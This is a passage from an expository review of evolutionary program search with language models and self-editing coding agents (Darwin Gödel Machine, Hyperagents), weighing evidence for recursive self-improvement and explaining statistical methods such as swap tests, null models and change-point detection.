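With a target of zero, reducing an error from 0.10 to 0.09 counts the same as reducing it from 0.010 to 0.009. The system backtracks or borrows from another island when a running average of this proportional improvement falls below a threshold. Even with these measures, the best of ten runs had an error about 3,200 times smaller than the worst, although both were better than the corresponding OpenEvolve runs.

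*PACEvolve++* (2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, describes gains that shrink roughly logarithmically over a run, until the differences between candidates are about as small as the noise in their scores.

### Model, budget or selection?

When an evolved program beats earlier ones, the credit may belong to the language model, which might have written the program without any evolution. It may also belong to the number of attempts. If an independent proposal has a chance *q* of reaching a given score, the best of *n* proposals reaches it with probability

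1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If each independent proposal has a 1% chance of success (*q*), the chance that at least one succeeds is 47% for 64 proposals and 99% for 500, even though no program has inherited anything. Zhang and colleagues measured ability without evolution by taking the best of 12 attempts, while an evolutionary run usually had 300. Their results therefore can't show how much of the gain came from selection.

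To separate these causes, an experimenter can give the same model the same prompts and budget under three conditions.

| Condition | Does the model see earlier programs? | How are those programs chosen? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | No | – |
| Inheritance only | Yes | At random from those that run |
| Evolution | Yes | Higher scores are favoured |

In each condition, the experimenter keeps the best program at the end. Independent sampling shows what the model can achieve within the budget without earlier programs to build on. The gain from adding inheritance shows whether earlier programs help the model, and any further gain under evolution shows whether the choice of those programs matters.

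Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) made nearly this comparison in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. They tested both simpler conditions against ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, and against AIDE, a system designed for machine-learning competitions.

| Tasks | Budget per task | Evolutionary system | Independent sampling did at least as well | Inheritance only did at least as well |
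|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Optimisation problems | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Inheritance clearly helped in the competitions, but the researchers detected little added benefit from favouring high scores in any of the three domains. This doesn't show that selection is useless, because they could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem, and those runs used a mixture of models while the simpler methods always used the strongest. ShinkaEvolve also often edits parts of a file instead of rewriting it, which may have held it back. A cleaner test would change only how the inheritance-only method chooses parents.

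*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) reports a result in favour of evolution for writing programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among different services. Every method used Claude Haiku 4.5 and 64 proposals, with ten runs each. Prompting alone gained little after the first few proposals, while evolution kept finding better programs. The comparison can't show whether inheritance or selection helped, because evolution added both at once.

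These results are compatible. If a model can write a near-optimal program in one attempt, enough independent attempts will produce one. Evolution helps more when each improvement depends on an earlier one that the model would be unlikely to reproduce from scratch.

People can also produce gains, by giving hints or reformulating the problem. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square contains expert hints, and with them it found the best known arrangement in all three runs. With a minimal prompt, it did so in one of three. Gideoni and colleagues also reformulated the uncertainty inequality problem, in which a lower number is better. Under the original formulation, AlphaEvolve and all the methods they tested had lowered the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Under the new one, all the tested methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. If someone had made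 this change partway through a run, the score would have improved suddenly. Similarly, the score in Tiwary and colleagues' experiment could rise only after they allowed lenses to evolve.

AlphaEvolve's results are hard to attribute for this reason. On the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, it found an arrangement of 593, while the other methods reached at most 438. But AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months adjusting goals and scoring rules for AlphaEvolve before it produced valid solutions.

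The language model itself can also change during a run. *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* compares FunSearch, which keeps the model's weights fixed, with a version that trains the model on the scores of its proposals. The trained version found better programs at all three budgets tested, and in most cases its advantage grew with the budget. Progress in such a system can speed up because the variation operator improves, even if selection does not change.

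Gideoni and colleagues evolved agent scaffolds, which are sequences of language-model calls, to answer competition mathematics questions. The scaffolds they selected lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy on held-out questions, partly because noisy scores had favoured lucky candidates. Asking the model each question several times and taking the most common answer worked better and lost only about five points.

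### The evolution-scaling hypothesis

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, conjecture that putting more computation into evolving agents will improve them further. They call this the evolution-scaling hypothesis and compare it to the known benefits of using more computation to train a model or letting it reason for longer. They use "evolution" to mean any lasting improvement that a deployed system makes from experience. Their own system keeps one agent rather than a population. A language model called the evolver diagnoses the agent's failures, proposes changes to its tools and stored knowledge, and accepts a change only if it passes tests.

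The hypothesis concerns the best performance that any method of updating an agent could achieve on a budget *C*:

*P**(*C*) = the highest expected performance among all methods that cost at most *C*.

Lin and colleagues conjecture that *P** always rises when *C* does, if the environment and the computation available for solving each task stay fixed. By definition, *P** can't fall as *C* rises, because any method that fits a small budget also fits a larger one. The empirical claim is that *P** never stops rising, which can't hold on a test where agents can reach 100%. This claim is also hard to refute, because when one method levels off, another might still have improved.

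The experiment used AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that use software tools, with 50 tasks for learning and 50 for testing. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 32% of the test tasks without updates and 64% with them. Performance rose as the number of update steps increased from one to 12, while a simpler method that stored workflows from past attempts soon stopped improving. Stronger evolver models also produced better agents. Removing the tests that changes had to pass lowered performance more than removing any other component, which suggests that selection contributed to the gain.

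This is good evidence that the method works, but weak evidence for a scaling law. Each step processed another ten attempts at tasks, so more steps meant more experience as well as more computation. With 50 test tasks, each score has a standard error of about seven percentage points, which is too large to reveal the shape of the curve. A stronger evolver has more knowledge and also uses more computation, so its success doesn't show the effect of computation alone.

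A better test would keep the models and the recorded experience fixed and vary only the amount of computation used for updates, by at least a factor of 100. It would measure performance on held-out tasks over many runs and compare evolution with independent proposals that use the same amount of computation. If the independent proposals did equally well at every amount, the benefit would come from sampling rather than from building on earlier updates. The experimenter should also vary the evolver and the agent separately, because *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) distinguishes the ability to write useful updates from the ability to benefit from them. An agent's performance might level off because it can't use good updates, even if the evolver keeps producing them.

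The hypothesis doesn't predict whether progress will be smooth or sudden. It is consistent with performance rising steadily with the budget, and also with performance barely changing over a tenfold increase in budget and then doubling.

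## Agents that change how they are improved

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve rewrite programs, but their own rules for proposing, selecting and testing changes stay largely fixed. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) therefore classifies them as precursors to recursive self-improvement, in which a change the system keeps also affects how it makes the next one.

Some people expect this feedback to make progress accelerate abruptly. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object that an explosion doesn't necessarily follow if improvements become harder to find or a shortage of something else slows the loop.

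### The feedback argument

The argument has three premises: agents can edit the process that improves them, some of these edits make later edits better, and the gains outpace the rising difficulty of finding more. The conclusion doesn't follow without the third premise. If an edit doubles an agent's skill at finding improvements, but the next improvement is three times as hard to find, progress slows.

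A simple equation weighs growing skill against growing difficulty:

dC/dt = kC^r,

where C is capability, k sets the speed and r measures how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. If skill at finding improvements grows as C^a and the difficulty of finding them grows as C^b, then r is a − b. At r = 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, C becomes infinite at time

C0^(1−r) / (k(r − 1)),

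where C0 is the starting capability. The table shows C when k is 0.1 and C0 is 1.

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |

With r = 2, C becomes infinite at time 10. At time 2, however, the three curves differ by only about 3%, so slow early progress doesn't rule out a later explosion. When r is just above 1, the timing of the explosion is also very sensitive to its value. At r = 1.1, C would not become infinite until time 100.

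This kind of acceleration differs from the end of an epoch because the curve for r = 2 has no flat stretch or step and doesn't depend on finding a rare portal. Whether it contains a jump depends on the trend used for comparison, as it did for the *Great Eastern*. The rise from 10 to 100 is far ahead of a linear or exponential trend, but exactly on a hyperbolic one.

### Why growth cannot become infinite

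No real system can reach infinite capability, so the equation must stop applying before the blow-up. One reason it stops applying is that editing and testing take time. If each round takes at least an hour and can multiply capability by no more than ten, capability can't grow faster than exponentially in the long run, however strong the feedback was at first.

Another reason is that feedback may speed up only part of the process. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which training a model involves two necessary processes whose computing costs add up. Overall efficiency A then satisfies

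1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2,

where A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two processes. Suppose both start at 1, which makes A equal to 0.5, and AI can improve only A2. Making A2 a hundred times as high raises A to 0.99, and no further improvement to A2 can take A past 1. Some processes also have low ceilings of their own. Software that gets half of a chip's possible performance can improve only twofold.

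Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, a period of self-sustaining acceleration that ends when a bottleneck limits further growth. Feedback could therefore produce a real jump in capability even if unlimited growth is impossible. An experimenter who saw only the spurt could not tell at what level of capability it would stop.

### Three systems that edit their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model with fixed weights and code that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The copy joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

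The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests instead of proofs. It assumes that an agent that gets better at programming tasks will also get better at rewriting agents, since both are programming.

That assumption is doubtful for other kinds of task. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at editing its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine also uses a fixed procedure to turn test logs into instructions, which its agents can't edit. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program that contains both the agent that performs the task and the improver that rewrites that agent, and it can edit both. In the main experiments, hyperagents could not edit the rules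 for choosing parents and testing offspring.

In *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026), lineages share what they have learned. The system chooses two parents at a time, mainly by score but with some preference for agents that solve an unusual set of tasks. Each parent sees both parents' code changes and test logs before it rewrites itself, so a useful tool can spread from one lineage to another.

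| System | Test | Rounds | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified | 80 | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 80 | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Hyperagents | Polyglot | 80 | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| Hyperagents | Predicting which papers conferences accepted | 100 | 0% | 71.0% |
| Hyperagents | Designing rewards for a simulated robot | 100 | 0.060 | 0.372 |
| Group-Evolving Agents | SWE-bench Verified | 30 | 20.0% | 71.0% |
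| Group-Evolving Agents | Polyglot | 20 | 38.2% | 88.3% |

SWE-bench Verified tests agents on fixing problems in existing software, and Polyglot tests them on writing code in several programming languages. The figures for hyperagents are medians over five runs. These results support the premise that agents can edit at least part of the process that improves them and still function.

The gains also carried over to held-out tests. The best agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with 20.0% for the first agent. When the researchers replaced the language model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks and the first agent solved 19.0%.

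SWE-bench scores should be treated with some caution. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. It found that at least 59% of these had tests that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) rates the benchmark "Flawed". These faults affect the first agent as well as its descendants, so they undermine the absolute scores more than the gains.

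### Steps in the curves

The best score so far rises in steps in any such experiment, so the scores along a lineage are more informative. In the lineage of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent on SWE-bench, the agents from rounds 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, but later descendants outperformed every earlier agent. The lineage could continue after these small drops because the archive kept the weaker agents available as parents. Zhang and colleagues also describe agent 24, whose changes led to a burst of further improvements.

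Among the edits that Weng and colleagues list for the top group-evolving agents, one raised the score by 22 percentage points, several by 10, and others by only one or two, which is within the noise of the tests. A few edits therefore produced much of the improvement, but none took an agent from failure to near-complete success.

Weng and colleagues report that their agents began improving faster midway through the run. They suggest that the archive by then held enough different ideas to combine. The best agent did draw on 17 ancestors, compared with nine for the best agent from their version of the Darwin Gödel Machine. But they also switched to a stronger language model two-thirds of the way through the SWE-bench run and halfway through the Polyglot run, which could also explain the acceleration.

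Their version of the Darwin Gödel Machine switched models on the same schedule and produced about as many agents, but reached only 56.7% on SWE-bench and 68.3% on Polyglot. This is some evidence that sharing helps, though the two SWE-bench scores may come from test sets of different sizes. The 56.7% matches 34 of 60 tasks and the 71.0% matches 355 of 500, but neither score is possible on a test set of the other size.

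The largest change in the table, from 0% to 71% on predicting which papers conferences accepted, came partly from correcting the format of the answers. The first hyperagent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required form. Each answer was either "accept" or "reject" and, judging by notes that one agent stored during a run, conferences had accepted about half of the papers, so an agent that guessed at random in the right format would have scored about 50%. The evolved agents did learn more than the format, since they also beat a reviewing program that other researchers had designed by hand, which scored 63%. But the largest part of the rise may have come from correcting the format.

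### Does the evolved improver work better?

The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents papers both test whether changes to the improver matter by repeating their experiments with the original improver making every edit. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. With hyperagents, the median score stayed at 0% on paper acceptance and reached 0.213 on robot rewards, compared with 71% and 0.372 when the improver could change. Both systems also performed worse without the archive, when each new agent replaced its parent.

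These comparisons show that letting the improver change helps over a whole run, but not that a late improver is better than an early one, because the agents being edited also change. A late improver might do well only on code that it or its ancestors wrote. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) defines a swap test that separates the improver's effect from that of the agent it edits. An early and a late improver each start from the same agent with the same budget, and the experimenter compares the agents they produce.

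Zhang and colleagues ran such a test in their study of hyperagents. They took one hyperagent from each of five runs on paper acceptance and robot rewards, and gave each one the new task of grading solutions to Olympiad-level math problems. They kept the improver fixed for 50 rounds and measured how much accuracy the best resulting agent gained on held-out problems.

| Improver | Agent it started from | Median gain in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
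|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0 | 0 to 13 |
| Original | Evolved | 10 | 0 to 56 |
| Evolved | Original | 62 | 55 to 66 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 63 | 54 to 63 |

The evolved improver accounts for nearly all of the gain. It had acquired features such as a log of past scores and a memory of which changes had worked. Improvers from the Darwin Gödel Machine produced no gain in the same test, even though the researchers had adapted that system by hand to the two earlier tasks.

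This is good evidence that some edits make later edits better. The size of the effect is harder to judge because the original agent again scored zero for failing to use the required format. Some of the 62 points therefore reflect the improver's ability to make an agent give valid answers at all, which is a useful skill but one that an improver can learn only once.

In another experiment, the researchers ran hyperagents on the grading task for 200 rounds and let the improver keep changing. Runs that began with an evolved hyperagent reached a median of 64%, and runs that began with the original reached 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. If improvements compounded strongly, the early lead should have grown. The original hyperagents may have caught up by evolving good improvers, or both groups may have approached the limit of what the language model could do on this task. A human-designed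 grader scored 67%, which makes such a limit plausible. Zhang and colleagues say their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

Few other studies have tested the improver this carefully. Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies of self-improving systems, and 26 of them claimed to have produced a better improver. Only four of the 26 compared an early and a late improver from identical starting points with equal budgets. Of the 90 studies that called their own system recursive self-improvement, 60% tested it on held-out tasks, but only 22% repeated the whole process at least twice and tested the results. To show that gains compound, a study would need a series of swap tests in which each new improver beats the previous one by a wider margin.

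*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey posted in September, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at making further ones, but it finds no study that establishes that improvement reliably accelerates.

Testing may also limit these systems, because every new agent has to attempt the tasks, even if a better improver can make each edit more valuable. A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Weng and colleagues estimate that one of their runs cost about $13,000, mostly for testing agents.

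### How strong is the feedback in AI development?

The three systems edit the code around a language model but can't retrain the model itself. At AI companies, models help researchers build better models, and Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of this larger feedback loop. Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company can train an equally capable model with half the computing power.

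Higher efficiency affects later progress in two ways. It can make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and it produces more capable models that help with the search. Cunningham and colleagues describe each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Elasticities multiply along a path and add across paths, so the exponent in the growth equation, now applied to efficiency, is

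r = e1 + e2 × e3.

Here e1 is the direct effect of efficiency on the rate of further improvement, e2 is the effect of capability on that rate, and e3 is the effect of efficiency on capability. If r is above 1, progress accelerates even without more researchers or computing power. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, e1 alone is well below 1, so any acceleration has to come from AI's contribution to research.

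The calculation starts from estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. At that rate of return, each tripling of efficiency must at least triple research effort for acceleration to sustain itself. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks. Each point must therefore raise research effort by about 15%.

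Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9%, so 7 points would less than double research effort. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that the company's Claude models made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16 points by which Claude models had improved since February 2025. They think the reported gain is probably too high, but also that the benefit per point has been rising.

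The conclusion that the loop is still too weak depends on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. With the same growth in research effort, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. A lower published estimate of 2.5-fold a year would raise the threshold to about 18%. Faster growth in research effort would also raise it, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding assistance had grown a hundredfold in six months.

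Even if the loop became self-sustaining, the acceleration could be narrow, because only abilities that help to improve algorithms feed back into it. Models could improve quickly at programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but slowly at work that is harder to check.

### The jump from apes to humans

Human evolution is the usual example of a small design change that produced a huge gain in capability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", argues that modest changes to our ancestors' brains abruptly increased what they could do. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has the same main parts, but only humans have built cities and spacecraft. If the same is true of AI, a few edits to an agent might transform its abilities.

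Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that evolution was not selecting our ancestors for technological ability. A change that would have made an ape much better at developing technology might have done little for its survival, so such changes could remain unused for a very long time. A search directed at technological ability would have found them earlier, and ability would have risen more gradually.

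Christiano's argument implies that directed evolution should progress fairly smoothly in whatever the score rewards, with jumps more likely in abilities it doesn't reward. The Avida experiments only partly support this. Lenski and colleagues rewarded the logic function EQU from the start, but it still appeared in a single step because partly built versions received no reward.

Yudkowsky's example is also weaker evidence than it first appears. It is a single case, and it drew attention because the gain was large. People with brains much like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, and much of the later growth in technology came from people passing on and improving what they had learned, without a comparable change in their brains. Apes also could not edit the process that produced them. Their evolution therefore suggests that a small change can have large effects, which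 makes jumps in directed evolution plausible, but it is poor evidence that self-editing agents would keep accelerating.

The Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents choose parents largely by how well they perform tasks, so selection rewards skill at improving agents only indirectly, much as it rewarded technological ability in apes. If Christiano's argument is right, experimenters should expect a sudden gain in that skill more than in any other. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, instead guides evolution with a measure based on clades, where a clade is an agent and all its descendants. Selecting agents for how well their descendants do should make skill at improving agents grow earlier and more gradually. Swap tests at regular intervals in both kinds of system could check this prediction.

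## How to observe a transition in a running experiment

Much of the evidence so far has come from records researchers kept, such as frozen bacteria, family trees in Avida and archives of earlier agents. Without such records, an experimenter has only a curve of scores, which can rise suddenly for many reasons. The experimenter therefore needs to decide what to record before the run starts.

### An observation plan

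Suppose an experimenter evolves coding agents, with 200 agents per generation and a test of 100 tasks. Each step below prevents a particular mistake.

1. Fix the measure, the unit of time and the size of gain that will count as a jump. Otherwise, the experimenter can choose a combination afterwards that makes an ordinary gain look sudden. The unit should also keep its meaning if the settings change. An early study of Avida, *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*, counts time in updates because they don't depend on population size.
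2. Record continuous sub-scores as well as passes and failures, for example the share of a task's checks that an agent passes. All-or-nothing scoring can otherwise make gradual improvement look like a jump.
3. Save every agent's genotype and parent, and log every change to the language model, the test or the settings. Without lineages, nobody can separate the origin of an ability from its spread. Without the log, a switch to a better model can look like an evolutionary breakthrough.
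4. Score the agents regularly on held-out tasks that play no part in selection or in the decision to stop. This prevents lucky scores and specialisation from counting as ability.
5. Repeat the whole run many times. A single run shows when an ability appeared once, but not how likely it was to appear by then. The Avida study reports the share of runs that had learned a task by 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 updates, which is meaningful even if some runs never learn it. If none of 20 runs succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%.
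6. Run a null model, which is the same system without selection or interaction. This prevents the experimenter from crediting selection with something that chance would have produced anyway.

Saving everything can take a lot of storage. *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (Ferguson and Lalejini, 2026) suggests running the experiment without detailed records first, then repeating the interesting runs with the same random seeds and saving everything. This works only if the system behaves identically the second time. A language model that runs on a company's servers may not, so experimenters who use one should save its proposals as they arrive.

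### The luckiest of 200 agents

Imagine that all 200 agents are equally good and solve each task with a probability of 50%. An agent's score on 100 tasks then has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05,

or 5 percentage points. The highest of 200 such scores is, on average, about 2.75 standard errors above the mean. The best agent therefore appears to be about 14 points better than the rest, with a score of 64%, and an exact copy of it would score 50% on average.

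Plotting the best score so far can make noise look like progress. Even if the agents never improved, the best score would typically reach about 67% after ten generations and 70% after a hundred, which would look like a burst of progress followed by slow refinement.

Testing every agent on 400 tasks would only halve the apparent lead, to 7 points. Retesting just the leaders takes fewer attempts. The original test takes 20,000 attempts per generation, and giving the top ten agents 1,000 new tasks each adds 10,000. Each new score has a standard error of 1.6 points. The highest of the ten scores would still be about 2.4 points too high, so the winner needs one more test before anyone publishes its score.

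### The Resolution Hypothesis

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Resolution Hypothesis* that this kind of noise is the main reason language-model agents stop improving. In their view, the models do propose helpful changes, but the tests are too noisy to identify them. They studied seven methods that keep a model's weights fixed and evolve its prompts, written skills, memories or surrounding code, using six language models and 1,030 evolutionary runs.

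Two quantities determine how hard it is to compare methods. The evaluation noise, σ, measures how much an agent's score varies when it repeats the same test. The run-to-run variation, τ, measures how much the true quality of the final agents differs between runs of the same method. An experimenter who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ points, at the usual 5% significance level, needs about

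15.7 × (σ² + τ²) / Δ²

runs of each method.

Zeng and colleagues collected 171 results from nine papers, in which the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of the results included a variance estimate. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the typical standard deviation of a single run was 4.1 points, so the difference between two runs of the same method would have a standard deviation of 5.8 points. Confirming a 3.4-point lead there would take 23 runs per method. With one run per method, the researchers would have identified the best of four methods only 33% of the time, versus 25% by guessing at random.

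They also tested whether selection could identify better skills within a run. With one attempt per skill on a task, selecting by score picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time. Language models that judged the full record of an attempt did no better. This was a harsh test, because a single pass or failure is weak evidence of a skill's quality and real runs usually combine results from several tasks.

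The complete runs are stronger evidence. For two of the methods on Terminal-Bench, scores on the 18 tasks used for selection rose by 7 to 9 points during evolution, which is less than two tasks. When the researchers retested the agents eight times on the same tasks, the change ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2. If the agents had merely specialised in those tasks, the gain would have persisted in the retest, so most of it was luck.

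Noise can also produce a false plateau. An ordinary candidate sometimes got an unusually high score and became the current best. No later candidate could beat that score, so evolution stalled within four rounds. The record would show a jump followed by an epoch, although neither had occurred. When Zeng and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per candidate in one of the methods, the mean final score over 16 runs rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best run's score rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. Retesting the current best agent alongside each challenger takes less compute and also keeps one lucky score from blocking progress.

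These results may not apply to systems such as AlphaEvolve, which often evolve programs that get the same score every time they are evaluated. Zeng and colleagues didn't test such systems, and their evidence about selecting individual candidates comes only from Terminal-Bench.

### What the null model should remove

The right null model depends on the claim. To test whether selection caused a gain, the experimenter can choose parents at random, as in the neutral control for activity statistics. To test a claim about interaction, the experimenter should let the programs change without interacting, as in Knierim and colleagues' experiments with random code.

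The null model for a claim about the best of many candidates is a set of equally good candidates tested with the same amount of noise. Zeng and colleagues used this null model to check whether language models propose any helpful skills. They tested 100 skills 16 times on each of ten tasks and estimated how well an agent would do with the best available skill for each task. The estimate rose from 49.2% with one random skill to 61.8% with all 100. But when they simulated 100 equally good skills, the same calculation gave 58.4%.

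Nearly three-quarters of the rise would therefore have appeared even if all the skills had been equally good. The remaining 3.4 points are evidence that some skills were better than others. The researchers also highlight a skill that scored 8.3 points above average across all ten tasks. This is less convincing, because its score had a standard error of up to 4 points. With an error that large, the luckiest of 100 equally good skills could score as much as 10 points above average. Selection was poor, but the available improvements may also have been small, so proposing better skills might help as much as testing them better.

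### Finding a step in a noisy curve

Change-point detection is a statistical method for deciding whether the level of a series changed and, if so, when. A simple version fits several descriptions to the data and gives each one a score:

n ln(S / n) + k ln n.

Here n is the number of measurements, S is the sum of the squared differences between the data and the description, and k is the number of fitted quantities. The description with the lowest score is the best. The last term penalizes complexity, which is necessary because a more complicated description almost always fits the data more closely.

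Suppose the agents' average held-out scores at ten checkpoints are 41, 43, 40, 42, 44, 52, 50, 53, 51 and 54.

| Description | S | k | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level, 47 | 270 | 2 | 37.6 |
| A straight line | 49 | 3 | 22.8 |
| Two levels, 42 and then 52 | 20 | 4 | 16.1 |

The fitted quantities include the amount of noise and, in the last row, the date of the change. Two levels, with a change between the fifth and sixth checkpoints, fit the data best.

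The straight line is essential to the comparison. The series 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 contains no step, yet the two-level description scores better than the one-level description (16.1 against 25.7). An experimenter who compared only these two would find steps in almost any steadily rising curve.

The formula also assumes that the noise at each checkpoint is independent. In an evolving population, each generation inherits from the one before, so random drift can keep the average high or low for a long time and create what looks like a new level. Searching for the best date can also produce false steps, because testing several dates makes it more likely that one will show a step by chance. To find out how often false steps occur, the experimenter can apply the same procedure to the null-model runs. If it reports a step in 8 of 40 such runs, a step in the real experiment isn't strong evidence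 of a transition. The best score so far is unsuitable for this analysis because it always rises in steps.

Even an excellent fit shows only that the level changed. The change in the ten scores above could come from a new ability, the takeover of a variant that arose much earlier, a switch to a stronger language model or an easier test. The date of the change is still useful, because the experimenter can check the log and the lineages between the fifth and sixth checkpoints.

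### Potentiation, first appearance and takeover

An ability can become likely, appear and spread at three different times, and each requires a different measurement.

| Event | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Potentiation | The share of restarts from a saved ancestor that evolve the ability |
| First appearance | The first agent that passes a direct test of the ability |
| Takeover | The share of the population that has the ability in each generation |

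Ferguson and Lalejini applied the restart method that Ferguson and Ofria had used in Avida to programs that had to classify a number as small, large or neither. They evolved 1,000 populations of 500 programs for up to 200 generations, and only three populations solved the problem. They restarted each of these populations 100 times from every generation before it solved the problem, which took about 36,700 additional runs.

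In one population, the best program's score rose from 48% to 75% at generation 28, but the chance of eventual success did not change substantially. At generation 39, that chance jumped from 1% to 40% while the best score stayed at 75%. A perfect program appeared at generation 75. Someone watching only the best score would have picked generation 28 as the important moment and missed the change at generation 39.

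The score was a better indicator in another population, where the chance of success rose from 5% to 62% at generation 93 and the best score rose from 75% to 76% in the same generation. But a one-point gain would have been easy to overlook.

With 100 restarts, an estimate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so these jumps are far too large to be noise. Smaller changes need more caution, because comparing every pair of neighbouring generations makes it more likely that at least one rise will appear by chance. Restarts from later generations also had fewer generations left, since every run ended at generation 200. This may explain part of the decline that Ferguson and Lalejini saw in the third population, whose chance of success fell substantially before it found a solution. Giving every restart the same number of additional generations would remove this problem.

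A replay shows when a transition became more likely, but not why. At generation 39 of the first population, the researchers found no mutation in the dominant lineage. A promising but rare program may have left enough copies to be safe from dying out by chance. If several mutations occur when the transition becomes more likely, the experimenter can insert each one separately into the ancestor and restart evolution from each version.

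Restarting from every generation is often too expensive. The experimenter can instead restart from widely spaced generations, then search the interval with the largest rise. Finding one lasting rise among 1,024 generations would take about ten rounds of halving the interval, or 1,000 restarts at 100 per round. This search could miss a brief rise followed by a fall, and it may still be too expensive for language-model agents. Weng and colleagues' runs cost about $13,000 each, so 100 full-length restarts from a single ancestor would cost $1.3 million.

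To detect when an ability first appears, the experimenter must test individual agents, because population-wide measures such as high-order entropy barely change when one agent gains an ability. But these tests can give wrong results. Knierim and colleagues found a program that scored 56 out of 64 on their test for self-copying, well above the threshold of 48. Each copy was shifted by two positions, but most of the program's bytes formed a repeating pattern that looked the same after the shift. Its working part would eventually have wrapped around to the front and broken. The experimenter should therefore check the earliest apparent successes by hand or with a longer test.

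*Does the Red Queen reign in the kingdom of digital organisms?* describes a way to measure takeover in Avida. The researcher marks one group of programs, lets it compete with unmarked programs in a population of fixed size, and records both groups' shares every generation until one group disappears. If the marked share grows from 10% to 50% in 22 generations, the ratio of marked to unmarked programs has grown ninefold, which implies an advantage of ln 9 / 22, or about 0.1 per generation. A steady advantage of this size is evidence of an ordinary takeover, even if the change in the population average looks abrupt.

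### Early-warning signals

Researchers in ecology and climate science look for signs that a system is close to an abrupt change, the best known of which is critical slowing down. A stable system returns to its usual state after a small disturbance, but it returns more slowly as that state becomes less stable. The effects of disturbances then last longer and accumulate. According to *Unifying deterministic and stochastic ecological dynamics via a landscape-flux approach* (2021), fluctuations grow in size and duration near the threshold.

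The error threshold shows how this can work in evolution. In the earlier example, the master sequence has 100 sites and leaves ten times as many offspring as its competitors. If a small disturbance changes its share of the population, the deviation shrinks by a factor of σ(1 − μ)^L per generation, where σ now stands for the master sequence's advantage.

| Mutation rate | Factor by which the deviation shrinks | Generations until it has halved |
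|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.66 | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 1.33 | 2.5 |
| 0.0225 | 1.03 | 26 |

An experimenter who slowly raised the rate towards the threshold of 0.023 could notice the slower recovery and stop in time.

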